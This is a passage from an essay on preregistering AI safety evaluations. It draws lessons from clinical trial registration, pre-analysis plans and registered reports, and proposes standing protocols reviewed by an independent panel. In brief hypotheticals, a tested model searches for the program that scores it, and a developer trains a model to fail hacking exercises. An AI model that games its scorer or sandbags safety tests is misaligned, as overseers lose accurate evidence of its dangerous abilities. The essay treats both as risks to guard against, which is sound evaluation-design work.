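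In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and built a five-stage reporting framework. The framework places preregistration in the design stage and the protocol for the runs in the stage before execution. However, their online platform fills in its cards automatically from published material, so it leaves commitments made before a run to separate registries that a card can link to. The platform covers about 102,000 published results, and 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one setting needed to reproduce the score. When a developer and an outsider reported on the same thing, the outsiders provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Most published results are therefore too incomplete to compare with a plan.

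### Registering the plan and changing it

Evaluators can file a plan on general scientific registries such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted, which record the date, but few people in AI do. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI research venues do not require preregistration, and that the preregistration workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 drew few submissions compared with the main conference.

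The evaluator may change the plan after registration but must keep the old text. Each entry in the amendment log should give the date, the old and new wording, the reason, and whether anyone had already seen scores. If they had, the report should give the result under both rules. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has a good example from 30 September 2026, about a score for how well models respond to correction. Under the old score, a model gained by fixing a mistake after a user pointed it out, but not by making fewer mistakes in the first place. Arena now assesses every turn of the conversation. The reason is sensible, but Arena also noted that the old score failed to capture an advantage of the newest frontier models. Readers need to be able to see when a change made after results are in benefits particular models.

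A registered plan does not stop anyone from reading the logs or trying new things, which answers another common objection, that exploratory work finds the surprises. The evaluator only has to present unplanned discoveries as exploratory. Suppose that in the second run the model ignores the simulated network and searches for the program that scores it. The plan doesn't cover this, but it may be the most important finding of the test, and the evaluator can still report it. I would also treat good and bad surprises differently. One clear demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, and a developer shouldn't wait for a registered follow-up before acting. A claim that the model cannot do something needs the planned test, because a model may also fail when the evaluator hasn't tried hard to make it succeed.

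### Registering before the model exists

A developer can also run all 100 exercises privately, see a score of 40, and then register the plan. The entry on earlier runs would have to be false or incomplete, but outsiders would struggle to prove it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, offer a way around this problem for researchers who use language models to label data. The researcher registers the plan now and runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards. This helps because nobody can tune a prompt on a model that does not exist yet.

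Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks in which they knew the right answer. They ran 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In the first task, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or an AI. Humans presumably wrote them all, so labelling 3% or more as AI counted as a false finding. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The later day should have fewer calories about half the time, so picking it in 53% or more of the pairs counted as a false finding.

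The researchers then checked how often a configuration that gave a false finding on one model also gave one on the next. It did not in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) in the review task and 32 of 44 (72.7%) in the diary task. Most of these cases involved the 14 models that were already out. On 25 March 2026 the researchers registered their protocol, including a rule for eligible models that excluded small and special-purpose versions. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had produced false findings on the model before it, and six of them did not produce one on Grok 4.20.

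The protection comes from the commitment rather than from newer models being harder to manipulate, since four of the six models released after registration still gave a false finding under at least one configuration. The wait for the next model is short, with a median of about ten days for someone who registers on a random date. When the researchers created real effects in the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a second measurement with the original model did.

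The diary result is weaker than it looks, however. A model that guessed at random would score at least 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, and a similar share of the false findings, 27%, carried over to the next model. Testing on the next model therefore removed the advantage of searching for a good configuration, but an honest researcher using the same low threshold would also get many false findings. Thomas and colleagues chose that threshold deliberately to detect small shifts, and note that a conventional significance test would require 59%. They also acknowledge that two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each are a narrow basis for conclusions.

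A safety evaluator usually can't wait for the next model, because the question is whether the current one is dangerous. But a developer could register a standing plan for its own next model. It would have to do so before training begins, rather than just before release, because it can use the model long before the public does. Prompts that work well on today's model may draw less out of its successor, so it is better for the plan to fix the amount of work on elicitation, as the hacking plan does, than the prompts themselves.

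### Public registration or registration with a delay

A detailed public plan can help a developer train to the test. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different data mixtures, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items with an AI judge and does not represent the live leaderboard, but most safety tests also use a fixed set. A developer that knew the 100 hacking exercises could teach its model to fail or refuse them while leaving its general hacking ability intact.

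One answer is for the registry to record the plan's date immediately and publish the text later. This protects the exercises and keeps an unreleased model confidential, but it defeats much of the purpose of registration. Until the text is public, readers may not know that a test took place, so they can't draw any conclusion from the developer's silence. Outside experts can't criticise a weak plan while there is still time to fix it. The developer could also file many plans and later reveal only the one that worked, which has the same effect as rerunning the test. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicates and that OSF makes plans public when the delay ends. Those rules help only if the developer files all its plans in the same registry and under names that others can connect.

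For most safety tests, I think the evaluator should publish the plan at once and hold back only the exercises. Everything in the hacking table, except perhaps the details of the pilot, could be public on 1 June without helping anyone cheat. The evaluator can commit to the secret exercises with a sealed copy or a hash and reveal them later, or show them to a trusted reviewer if they are too dangerous to publish. It could also write 300 exercises and draw 100 at random after the developer has handed over the checkpoint. If the developer's own staff write the exercises, delaying the plan won't keep the exercises from the people who train the model, so the company has to separate the two teams.

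## What registration has changed in science

Leading medical journals have required registration for publication since 2005, so medicine offers some of the best evidence on whether registered plans work. Medical researchers now report unwelcome results more often, but several other things changed at the same time, so registration may not be the cause. Studies in economics suggest that registration achieves little unless it comes with a detailed plan.

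### How editors made registration compulsory

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced a new rule in *Clinical Trial Registration*. Its 11 member journals, which included *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, would consider a clinical trial only if the researchers had entered it in a public registry by the time they enrolled the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolment after 1 July 2005, and researchers with older trials had until 13 September to register them. Each entry had to give the hypothesis, the treatments, the primary and secondary outcome measures, the target number of patients and the source of funding.

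A 1997 US law already required companies to register trials of drugs for serious diseases, but many didn't. According to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checked registrations for May to July 2004 and found that the government's own National Institutes of Health had registered 95% of the required trials it funded, while drug companies had registered 66% of theirs.

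The editors' rule had a much larger effect. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that registered trials in the main US registry rose by 73%, from about 13,000 to about 23,000, in the under five months spanning the September deadline. This before-and-after comparison cannot by itself separate the rule's effect from that of public anger over the drugs Vioxx and Paxil, which was also pushing companies towards openness. But the surge came around the deadline, and Zarin said in *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies* that it began only after the editors' announcement.

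The editors had this leverage because researchers and companies both wanted to publish in their journals. Academic careers depend on publications, and Ganguli's *A Question of Quality* reports that universities showed the most dramatic surge in registrations before the deadline. Drug companies want doctors to read about their products in journals that doctors trust. Because the 11 journals announced the same rule together, an author couldn't simply take an unregistered trial to a leading rival. The rule was also easy to apply, since an editor only had to compare the registration date with the date of the first enrolment. According to Bhatt's *Registration of clinical trials* (2008), companies and researchers initially resisted because they feared extra work and harm to competition. They then registered in large numbers.

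Habibzadeh (2011), in *Clinical trial registration*, pointed out that the rule is meant to get every trial reported, yet it requires editors to reject unregistered trials, which keeps their results out of the journal. The threat of rejection works well on researchers who are planning a trial but poorly on those who have already finished one.

Many of the early entries were nearly useless. In *Update on Trials Registration*, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) complained that some companies had typed "investigational drug" where the registry asked for the drug's name. These journal editors responded by requiring 20 fields and refusing entries with uninformative wording. Zarin and colleagues found that the share of industry entries with such vague drug names fell from 10% to 2% over the summer of 2005. However, companies left the primary outcome blank in 24% of the 2,670 trials they registered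 in that period, which made it impossible to detect outcome switching in those trials.

The editors' rule filled the registry quickly, but many researchers still registered their trials after starting them. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, published in 2026, cites a systematic review in which researchers had registered only 3% of trials on time in 2009 and 21% in 2013. In more recent samples, researchers registered 58.6% of rheumatology trials and 69% of trials from Switzerland on time.

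### Two records of the same antidepressant trials

The editors were responding partly to companies' failure to report harms from antidepressants, according to *Compliance of clinical trial registries*. Antidepressants have also provided one of the clearest measurements of selective reporting, because the FDA keeps its own record of the trials. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug, and specify the trial's methods in advance. It later submits the results and raw data, which the FDA's statisticians reanalyse.

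Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, then searched for a journal article on each trial. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published, 11 were published as if they were positive, and only three were published as negative or questionable.

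The published articles covered 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA's data showed that the true share was 51%. The journals also exaggerated the effect of each of the 12 drugs. The average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. Eleven articles presented a disappointing trial as a success by highlighting a result other than the planned primary outcome, and nine of them left the planned outcome out entirely.

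This study compares two accounts of the same trials, so it measures the distortion directly. It has no before-and-after comparison, and it can't show whether authors held back the bad results or journals rejected them. It also gives reason to doubt that registration alone achieves much. All 74 trials had a plan on file with the FDA before the results came in. The plans kept the regulator well informed but did almost nothing for journal readers, who could not easily compare an article with its plan.

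Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. In the table, "faithful" means that a journal article's conclusion matched the FDA's.

| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Median number of patients per trial | 148 | 440 |
| Trials with a faithful article | 54% | 73% |
| Trials without a positive result that have a faithful article | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
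| Exaggeration of the drugs' effect, in standard deviations | 0.10 | 0.05 |

(The figure of 4 out of 37 differs slightly from the 3 out of 36 in the 2008 article.) All the improvement came from trials with disappointing results, since companies had always published nearly all their successes. Of the eight newer trials without a faithful article, six were never published. The other two appeared only in a combined article, which used a different method from the planned one to account for patients who dropped out. The new method produced a significant result, which was reported in the abstract, while the two original failures were reported on the fifth page of the results.

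The list of trials also gives each one's public registry number, if it had one. Of the 15 disappointing trials, eight had a number, and six of those eight were reported faithfully in an article. Of the seven without a number, only one was reported faithfully, and the other six were the only trials of the 15 never published. This fits the idea that a public entry makes a trial harder to hide. But five of the seven trials without a number tested the same drug, vilazodone, so the pattern could equally reflect how that drug's sponsors behaved or how old its trials were.

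The improvement from 11% to 47% is a before-and-after comparison with a wide margin of error. Turner and colleagues estimate that the odds of a faithful article rose 6.6-fold, but their data are compatible with anything from 1.6-fold to 26-fold. When they counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration for the newer drugs disappeared. They think that the registration rule and a 2007 US law that made registration and results reporting compulsory probably played a major part, but they concede that lawsuits, public criticism and changing attitudes might have brought substantial improvement anyway. The newer trials were also three times as large (440 patients per trial, up from 148), which may have made them harder to ignore.

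The FDA had plans for the trials in both periods, so having a plan can't explain the change. If registration helped, it did so by letting outsiders find out about the trials and compare the articles with the plans.

Researchers can still describe a failed trial favorably even when it is in a public registry. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 antidepressant trials, most of them from the 2008 study. It identifies 15 disappointing trials whose journal articles also reported negative results. Five of those articles still concluded in the abstract that the treatment worked.

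### Fewer successes in heart trials

Another way to look for an effect of registration is to check whether trials succeed less often once researchers have to name their primary outcome in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute at more than $500,000 a year each. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8%) did.

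The registry opened in 2000. Kaplan and Irvin classified all 25 later trials as registered before publication, and none of the 30 earlier ones. They therefore suspected that researchers in the earlier trials had measured many outcomes and presented the most successful one as the main result.

Their best evidence for this is that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main measure afterwards, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the trials, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their primary outcome. That range, 48% to 56%, is close to the earlier period's 57%.

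Several rival explanations fit the data poorly. Later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of earlier trials. Industry contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made success more likely if it had any effect. A shortage of promising new drugs is also an unlikely cause, because the FDA had already approved all the treatments. Journals' preference for positive results would have raised the success rate, and large trials like these nearly always reach a journal anyway.

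Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for an added treatment to help. The institute had also become more involved in designing and running the trials. It helped run nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

The dates also make it hard to credit registration with the decline. Researchers had begun 18 of the 25 "registered" trials before the registry existed, and two of the 25 came out in the year it opened. Most of these teams therefore can't have used it to record a plan before enrolling patients, although they may have registered before they saw the results. Every later trial counts as registered and every earlier one as unregistered, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes over time. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot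 show that registration caused the decline.

Broader studies of medicine have had mixed results. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) cites two of them. Fang and Humphreys found no change in how published results clustered around the usual cut-off for statistical significance after medical journals began to require registration. Oostrom found that registration requirements reduced the tendency of drug trials to favour their sponsor's product. Both findings could be true, since researchers can stop switching the main measure and still search for significant results among the others. But they are a good reason not to credit registration with the whole drop from 57% to 8%.

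### Registration with and without a plan

The American Economic Association's registry requires only a few basic details about a study, and attaching a full analysis plan is optional. About half of those who register attach one, which let Brodeur and colleagues separate the effect of registering a study from the effect of planning the analysis.

They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Researchers had preregistered 83 of these studies, 44 with an analysis plan and 39 without. One of the main tests compared the number of results just on either side of the cut-off for significance. If researchers report whatever they find, the two counts should be about equal. An excess on the significant side suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses until the results were significant, or that journals preferred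 studies with significant results.

Registration by itself made no detectable difference to the pile-up of results at the cut-offs for statistical significance. The pile-up at the most common cut-off, the 5% level, was smaller among studies with a pre-analysis plan and among registered studies that explained their choice of sample size. Researchers chose whether to write a plan, so this doesn't prove that the plans caused the difference. Careful researchers may both write plans and avoid searching their data for significant results. Brodeur and colleagues counted a study as preregistered if it was registered at any time before the trial's listed end date. Some researchers may have seen much of their data before they registered, which would make registration look less effective than it is when done on time.

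Compulsory plans might also work less well than voluntary ones. Most researchers who now write plans do so because they want to, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that the association might not hold if journals or funders required everyone to file one. The experience with "investigational drug" supports their warning.

Even voluntary plans vary a great deal. In *Pre-Analysis Plans*, Ofosu and Posner (2021) examined 195 plans that economists and political scientists registered between 2011 and 2016, and compared 93 of them with the resulting papers. They checked whether each plan was clear, precise and complete enough to stop researchers from changing their hypotheses afterwards. They found large differences between plans, and Brodeur and colleagues read the study as showing that plans are often not comprehensive enough. Like the audits of medical registries, the study describes how people use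 plans and doesn't measure the plans' effects.

In psychology, preregistration usually means a full analysis plan, and many journals expect authors to disclose any departure from it. Economics has no such norm. But a record of the original design is useful only if somebody compares it with the article. Franco and colleagues did this in 2016 for experiments run through a shared US survey programme that keeps every questionnaire on file. Brodeur and colleagues report that about 40% of the studies left out some of their experimental conditions, and about 70% left out some of the outcomes in the questionnaire. The comparison can't show whether researchers would have left out more if the questionnaires had not been kept on file.

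Some departures from a plan are improvements, so a rule against all departures would do harm. Brodeur and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee and colleagues that avoids this problem. Researchers would publish a short report giving the results of the planned analyses as far as possible, and a full paper that may include analyses they thought of after seeing the data. An AI evaluator could easily do the same by publishing a one-page table of the planned scores alongside a longer report on everything else it noticed.

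### What carries over to AI evaluation

The lesson about detail applies almost unchanged to AI evaluations. An AI developer that registers "cyber evaluation, model to be confirmed" has given too little detail, as the drug companies did in 2005. A registry for AI evaluations would need compulsory fields and someone with the authority to reject empty ones, and readers would need to see the plan beside the result.

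The antidepressant studies were possible only because a regulator held the full file on every trial in a company's application. No public body holds a comparable file of every test that a developer runs on an AI model. The British and American AI institutes see only the tests they run themselves. Nobody can therefore calculate the AI equivalent of the gap between 94% and 51%, or find out later whether registration has narrowed it. If developers had to place all their test logs in escrow, the holder would have the records needed to do this, even if it published only summaries at first.

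A clinical trial takes years and involves hundreds of patients, their doctors and an ethics committee, so a company can't easily run one in secret. Editors can also check the registration date against the date the first patient enrolled. An AI developer, by contrast, can run 100 hacking exercises overnight, and only a few employees need to know. A rule to register before starting is therefore much weaker for AI unless the test software records when the first run took place.

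A drug also stays the same, so a trial published three years late still describes the pill that doctors prescribe. An AI developer may have replaced the model by then, which makes a late result little better than a hidden one. The deadline for publishing an AI evaluation therefore has to be measured in weeks or months.

Unlike drug companies, which hope to find an effect, developers testing for dangerous abilities usually hope to find nothing. Registration makes it harder for drug companies to claim an effect that isn't there. But if registered AI tests began to produce more null results, as the heart trials did, that would not be reassuring, because weak elicitation produces null results too. Better signs that registration was working would be more published scores above the danger threshold and more plans that commit the team to serious elicitation.

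AI developers don't need journals, because they publish results on their own websites and their sales don't depend on peer review. Outside evaluators could try to copy journal editors by jointly refusing to run unregistered tests, but they depend on developers for access, whereas *The Lancet* never depended on any one drug company. Large customers, insurers and governments are better placed, since developers need their business or permission. They could agree to disregard any claim that a model is safe unless the developer had registered the test behind it.

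Such a rule should not apply to bad news. Habibzadeh's objection is much more serious in AI evaluation than in medicine, because an unregistered test may be the only warning that a model can break into real networks.

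## Registered reports: acceptance before the results exist

Nobody has to read a registered plan before the test begins, so a weak plan can go unnoticed. A registered report adds expert review before the test and a publisher's promise to accept the study whatever the results. Psychologists have used the format since 2013, and their registered reports confirm their hypotheses much less often than ordinary papers do. The reviews are too slow to repeat for every new AI model, but one review could cover a series of models.

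### From protocol to publication

PCI Registered Reports, an online platform that reviews studies independently of any journal, publishes detailed rules for the format. The hacking test could follow them with almost no changes to the rules.

The evaluator first submits a protocol containing the question, the reasons for asking it and the full plan. Reviewers check that the question is answerable, the methods are sound, and the plan is detailed enough to prevent undisclosed changes later. They don't judge whether the question is important or new. They also look for positive controls, which show whether a test works. Here the evaluator could include an older model that solved about 40 of the exercises in a pilot. If it now solves only 10, something is wrong with the simulated networks, and a low score for the new model is uninformative.

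A reviewer who thinks ten days of work on prompts is too little can ask for twenty before the test begins. In ordinary peer review, the reviewer could only criticize the choice after the test was over.

Once the reviewers are satisfied, the platform provisionally accepts the study and registers the protocol. The evaluator runs the test, gets a 63, and submits a second manuscript with the results and conclusions. Reviewers now check only whether the controls worked, the evaluator followed the protocol and the conclusions fit the evidence. They can't reconsider whether the exercises were realistic, because they settled that in the first stage. The evaluator has to report every planned analysis, except in rare cases where everyone involved agrees that one was flawed, and may add others under a separate heading. The platform then publishes its recommendation and all the reviews. Some journals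 have agreed to accept, without further review, any study the platform recommends that meets their formal requirements.

### What the authors can still hide

Once a journal has provisionally accepted a paper, researchers can't openly rerun the evaluation or switch measures, and the journal can't reject the paper because of its results. But nobody is obliged to submit the second manuscript, which reports the results. If the developer wrote the protocol itself, or has a contract that lets it stop the evaluator from submitting it, the results can stay private.

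PCI Registered Reports allows authors to withdraw but makes the withdrawal public. It marks the acceptance as withdrawn, gives the reason and releases the protocol, even if the authors had asked to keep it private. Authors also can't withdraw one study from a normal report and publish the rest. A developer that withdrew after seeing a 63 would therefore attract the suspicion that the unravelling argument depends on.

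Delay is easier, because the platform readily changes the submission date it agrees with authors. It treats a study as withdrawn only when the authors are six months late and have also stopped answering enquiries. Authors can keep the protocol private for up to four years. A developer that kept answering enquiries could leave a score of 63 unpublished until the model was obsolete, so a version for AI needs a fixed deadline.

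The platform also refuses studies whose authors already know the outcome of the planned analyses. It grades the risk of such prior knowledge on six levels, and a study gets the best grade if its data don't exist yet. A developer could therefore get the best grade for a hacking test whose logs don't exist yet, even if it had run the same exercises on a nearly identical checkpoint the week before.

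### Fewer confirmed hypotheses

The best-known evidence on the format comes from Scheel and colleagues (2021). They looked at the first hypothesis in each published registered report in psychology and in a random sample of ordinary papers found by searching for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis". O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, notes that Scheel and colleagues did not match the two groups by journal or topic. O'Mahony therefore matched each of 170 registered reports, mostly from psychology and health research, with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period that were as close as possible in topic, design and the kind of people studied.

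| Measure | Ordinary papers | Registered reports | True hypotheses needed, ordinary | True hypotheses needed, registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis supported (Scheel and colleagues) | 96% | 44% | More than 100% | 46% |
| Average share of hypotheses at least partly supported (O'Mahony) | 78% | 46% | 86% | 48% |
| Average share of hypotheses fully supported (O'Mahony) | 62% | 35% | 67% | 35% |

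The last two columns test a rival explanation, that researchers choose different hypotheses for registered reports. A researcher who is guaranteed publication can risk testing an unlikely hypothesis. Many early registered reports were also replications. A special issue of the journal *Social Psychology*, titled *Registered Reports*, consisted of 15 articles that repeated important earlier studies. Replications in psychology often fail in any format. O'Mahony cites a project that repeated 100 findings and confirmed 39% of them.

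Suppose that a study detects a true effect 90% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. If a share t of the hypotheses is true, the expected share of positive results is

0.9t + 0.05(1 − t).

Solving for t gives the last two columns. If every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, only 90% of the results would be positive, so something besides the choice of hypotheses, such as selective reporting, must have contributed to Scheel and colleagues' 96%.

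The choice of hypotheses could in principle explain all of O'Mahony's smaller gap. But hypotheses would then have to be true 86% of the time in ordinary papers and only 48% of the time in registered reports on similar topics in the same journals. Those percentages assume that studies detect 90% of real effects, which is generous, since O'Mahony lists studies too small to detect real effects among the causes of psychology's failed replications. If studies detected only 70%, honest reporting could not produce a figure of 78% even if every hypothesis were true, although O'Mahony includes partly supported hypotheses, which makes that figure easier to reach. The format probably does remove a good deal of selective reporting, but we can't tell from these studies how much of the gap that explains.

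### Better studies, or more careful authors?

If first-stage review works, it should also improve the studies. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) summarises a test of this by Soderberg and colleagues. They asked 353 researchers to compare 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers. About half of the ordinary papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the rest covered similar topics in the same journals.

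Each reviewer rated one paper of each kind in random order. Reviewers scored the introduction and method before they read the results, so the results could not influence their opinion of the design. The registered reports had better average ratings on all 19 criteria. They scored much higher on the rigour of the method and analysis and on overall quality, but only slightly higher on novelty.

Soderberg and colleagues tried to conceal which papers were registered reports, but O'Mahony points out that most reviewers guessed correctly. Reviewers who approved of the format may have given those papers higher marks. Researchers also chose the format rather than being randomly assigned to it, and careful researchers may have been more likely to choose it. The comparison papers by the same lead authors only partly address this problem, because a researcher may save the best-planned project for a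 registered report.

Supporters of the format were also closely involved in this research. The Center for Open Science promotes registered reports, and one of O'Mahony's supervisors, Chris Chambers, helped found PCI Registered Reports.

However, O'Mahony also found that about 69% of the hypotheses in registered reports were clearly identifiable, against 68% in ordinary papers, so early review had not made them noticeably easier to find. The comparison may unfairly favor ordinary papers, since a hypothesis is easy to state clearly after the results are in. Still, reviewers of an AI protocol shouldn't assume that a plan is precise just because it has passed a review.

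### Missing protocols and long waits

Journals made mistakes when they introduced the format. Hardwicke and Ioannidis, in *Mapping the Universe of Registered Reports*, counted 91 journals that had adopted it by February 2018 and 91 finished reports. The 29 journals that answered their survey had received 334 protocols, provisionally accepted 87 and published 32 final reports. If the 32 came from the 87, the other 55 studies were still running or abandoned.

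Readers often had no way to tell which. O'Mahony reports that Hardwicke and Ioannidis found many journals that did not require authors to make accepted protocols public. Without the protocol, readers have to trust the journal's reviewers to notice a switched measure, and they may never hear of an abandoned study. O'Mahony also describes a later survey of journal policies by Montoya and colleagues, which found that just over half of the journals required authors to register the protocol in an outside repository. Some journals labelled ordinary papers as registered reports.

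Once researchers submit their results, they can be fairly confident of publication. *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, describes rejection at the second stage as "practically unheard of". Most of the risk and delay therefore comes earlier. *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* lists review time as a common worry, especially for students and researchers on short contracts. At PCI Registered Reports, the first round of first-stage review takes about four to eight weeks, and authors may then have to revise the protocol and wait for another round. Journals have also been slow to produce finished reports. *Premiering pre-registration at PLOS Biology* (Pariente, 2022) announced the journal's first one two years after the journal began offering the format.

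### Attempts in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have tried the format at workshops. After a small trial in computer vision, a workshop at the NeurIPS conference in December 2020 invited papers with no experimental results. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* explains that authors described the experiments they would run after acceptance. Reviewers had no scores to compare, so they had to judge the argument and the design. *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020) collects the papers, including one on how to choose the first examples a model should learn from. For 2021 the organisers proposed what NeurIPS called a full review cycle.

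Many machine-learning experiments are quick, which is a likely reason for the low turnout that Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams noted at both workshops. Waiting for reviewers first adds relatively little delay for a psychologist who needs months to recruit volunteers, and it avoids wasting those months on a bad design. A researcher who can get an answer overnight has less reason to wait.

The online post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* discusses a similar venue for AI safety research. Researchers would register their protocols, and a linked journal would guarantee publication of the results, including failures. This would save others from repeating the same experiments, and automated researchers might one day use thousands of small negative results to forecast how AI systems will behave.

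The post nevertheless concludes that the venue's drawbacks probably outweigh its benefits. A failed experiment teaches readers little unless they trust the people who ran it, so reviewers would have to check the quality of the work, and the best ones might have more valuable things to do. Writing up failures also takes time, and private research would stay outside the database. A promise to publish could bind researchers to release something dangerous, while staying silent after registering an experiment might reveal too much. The post suggests cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

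These objections are weaker for a test that evaluators repeat on many models. A positive control gives readers some evidence of the evaluators' competence, writing up each result mostly means filling in the same form, and reviewers only need to study the protocol once. The worry about dangerous results remains, so the protocol has to list, before the first run, which details the evaluator may leave out.

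### Too slow for one model at a time

Thomas and colleagues found a median wait of about ten days for the next eligible model. If releases come at random, that means one about every two weeks on average, or about 25 a year. At that rate, two to four new models would appear before a reviewer at PCI Registered Reports had finished the first round of comments.

Each developer has more time than this, about eight weeks between releases if the four developers in that study released models equally often. The first round of review would still take at least half of that time, and any revisions and the test itself would come after it.

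The evaluator could start while the model is still in training, because a protocol can identify the model by a rule. PCI Registered Reports also offers a scheduled track, in which authors submit a one-page summary and reviewers reserve a week at least six weeks later. The authors write the full protocol in the meantime. The scheduled track might work for one important release, but only if the developer can predict when the model will be ready. Using it for every release would mean asking reviewers to read almost the same protocol 25 times a year.

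### One protocol for a series of models

PCI Registered Reports already lets researchers publish several papers from one accepted protocol. Its "programmatic" track is for projects too large for a single article. Researchers state in the protocol which parts will become separate papers. In each paper, they must list the earlier ones and say which of the others are unfinished, rejected or withdrawn.

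A standing protocol for AI would go further, because nobody knows in advance how many models it will cover. It would need an eligibility rule instead of a list of models. In January, for example, reviewers might accept the hacking protocol for twelve months, covering every general-purpose model that a participating developer releases or starts using internally. When a developer nominates a final checkpoint, the evaluator tests it under the accepted plan without waiting for another first-stage review. One reviewer then checks within two weeks that the evaluator followed the protocol, and the results come out no later than 60 days after the last run.

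Under this arrangement the developer can't pick a convenient test once it knows what the model is good at. Readers also know which results to expect, so if a participating developer releases a model in May and no report appears by the deadline, they can tell that one is missing. This check doesn't work for models the developer uses only internally, because outsiders may not know they exist. The developer would have to notify the publisher of each one, and somebody would need the right to check that none were left out.

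If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read every exercise in its logs, so the evaluator should not give the same developer the same exercise twice. With 100 exercises per test, a set of 300 would last for three models, or about half a year if the developer releases one every eight weeks. The protocol has to explain how the evaluator will write new exercises and keep them equally difficult. Running the older model on each new set would help, since its score should stay close to 40 if the difficulty hasn't changed.

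A mistake in a standing protocol also affects more results than a mistake in a single report. If the reviewers approve a protocol that includes too little work on prompts, every model tested under it that year may look safer than it is. Approving protocols for a shorter period would limit the damage but require more reviews. A year seems a reasonable starting point, as long as the reviewers can suspend the protocol earlier.

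### Who could act as the journal

The publisher needs enough expertise to criticise the protocol, enough independence to publish an unfavourable score, and enough staff to check reports quickly. It also has to handle details that could help attackers.

An academic journal is independent and used to making this kind of promise, but its reviewers may lack access to the exercises, and its normal pace is too slow for the second stage. A machine-learning conference could review standing protocols on its annual schedule and leave the individual reports to someone else. The Frontier Model Forum has the expertise, but its members are the companies whose results it would have to publish. The British and American government institutes can probably handle dangerous details more easily than a journal, but they run evaluations themselves, so they shouldn't approve their own protocols.

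The best candidate is probably a small independent panel modelled on PCI Registered Reports, with paid reviewers and a separate budget. It could publish the reports on its own website and let journals publish them later. A government institute could examine the secret exercises and tell the panel whether they match the public description.

Developers don't need publications, so the pressure to take part and accept the panel's deadlines would again have to come from customers and regulators.

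### What would invalidate the protocol

Models and tools change quickly, so some protocols will stop working before they expire. A developer whose model has just scored 63 will also be tempted to claim that this has happened. The reviewers should therefore write the grounds for suspension into the protocol and decide whether they apply before seeing the new model's score. For the same reason, the evaluator should run the older model first. If that model normally solves 40 exercises, and the exercises are independent, it will solve fewer than 30 by chance only about 2% of the time.

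| Event | Consequence for the protocol | Consequence for the score |
|---|---|---|
| The older model solves fewer than 30 exercises | The evaluator repairs the test before the scored runs | None yet; the report describes the failure |
| The exercises leak, or a developer trains on them | Suspended until reviewers approve a new set | Published with a warning; a low score is no evidence of safety |
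| New tools let attackers get much more out of a model | Reviewers set a higher level of effort for later models | Published; a low score is no evidence of safety |
| The model finds the program that scores it | Suspended until the evaluator closes the gap | Published together with the logs of what the model did |
| New models solve nearly every exercise | Still valid for the threshold of 60 | Published as usual |
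| The developer refuses access without safeguards | Still valid for other developers | Listed as a refusal |

PCI Registered Reports treats scores bunched at the top of the scale as a quality problem, because the data may then be unable to answer the question. Anyone who wants to rank the models therefore has a reason to write harder exercises. But a model that solves 98 out of 100 exercises has clearly passed a threshold of 60, so the developer can't use the bunching to dismiss the result.

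## Contract terms that let the evaluator publish

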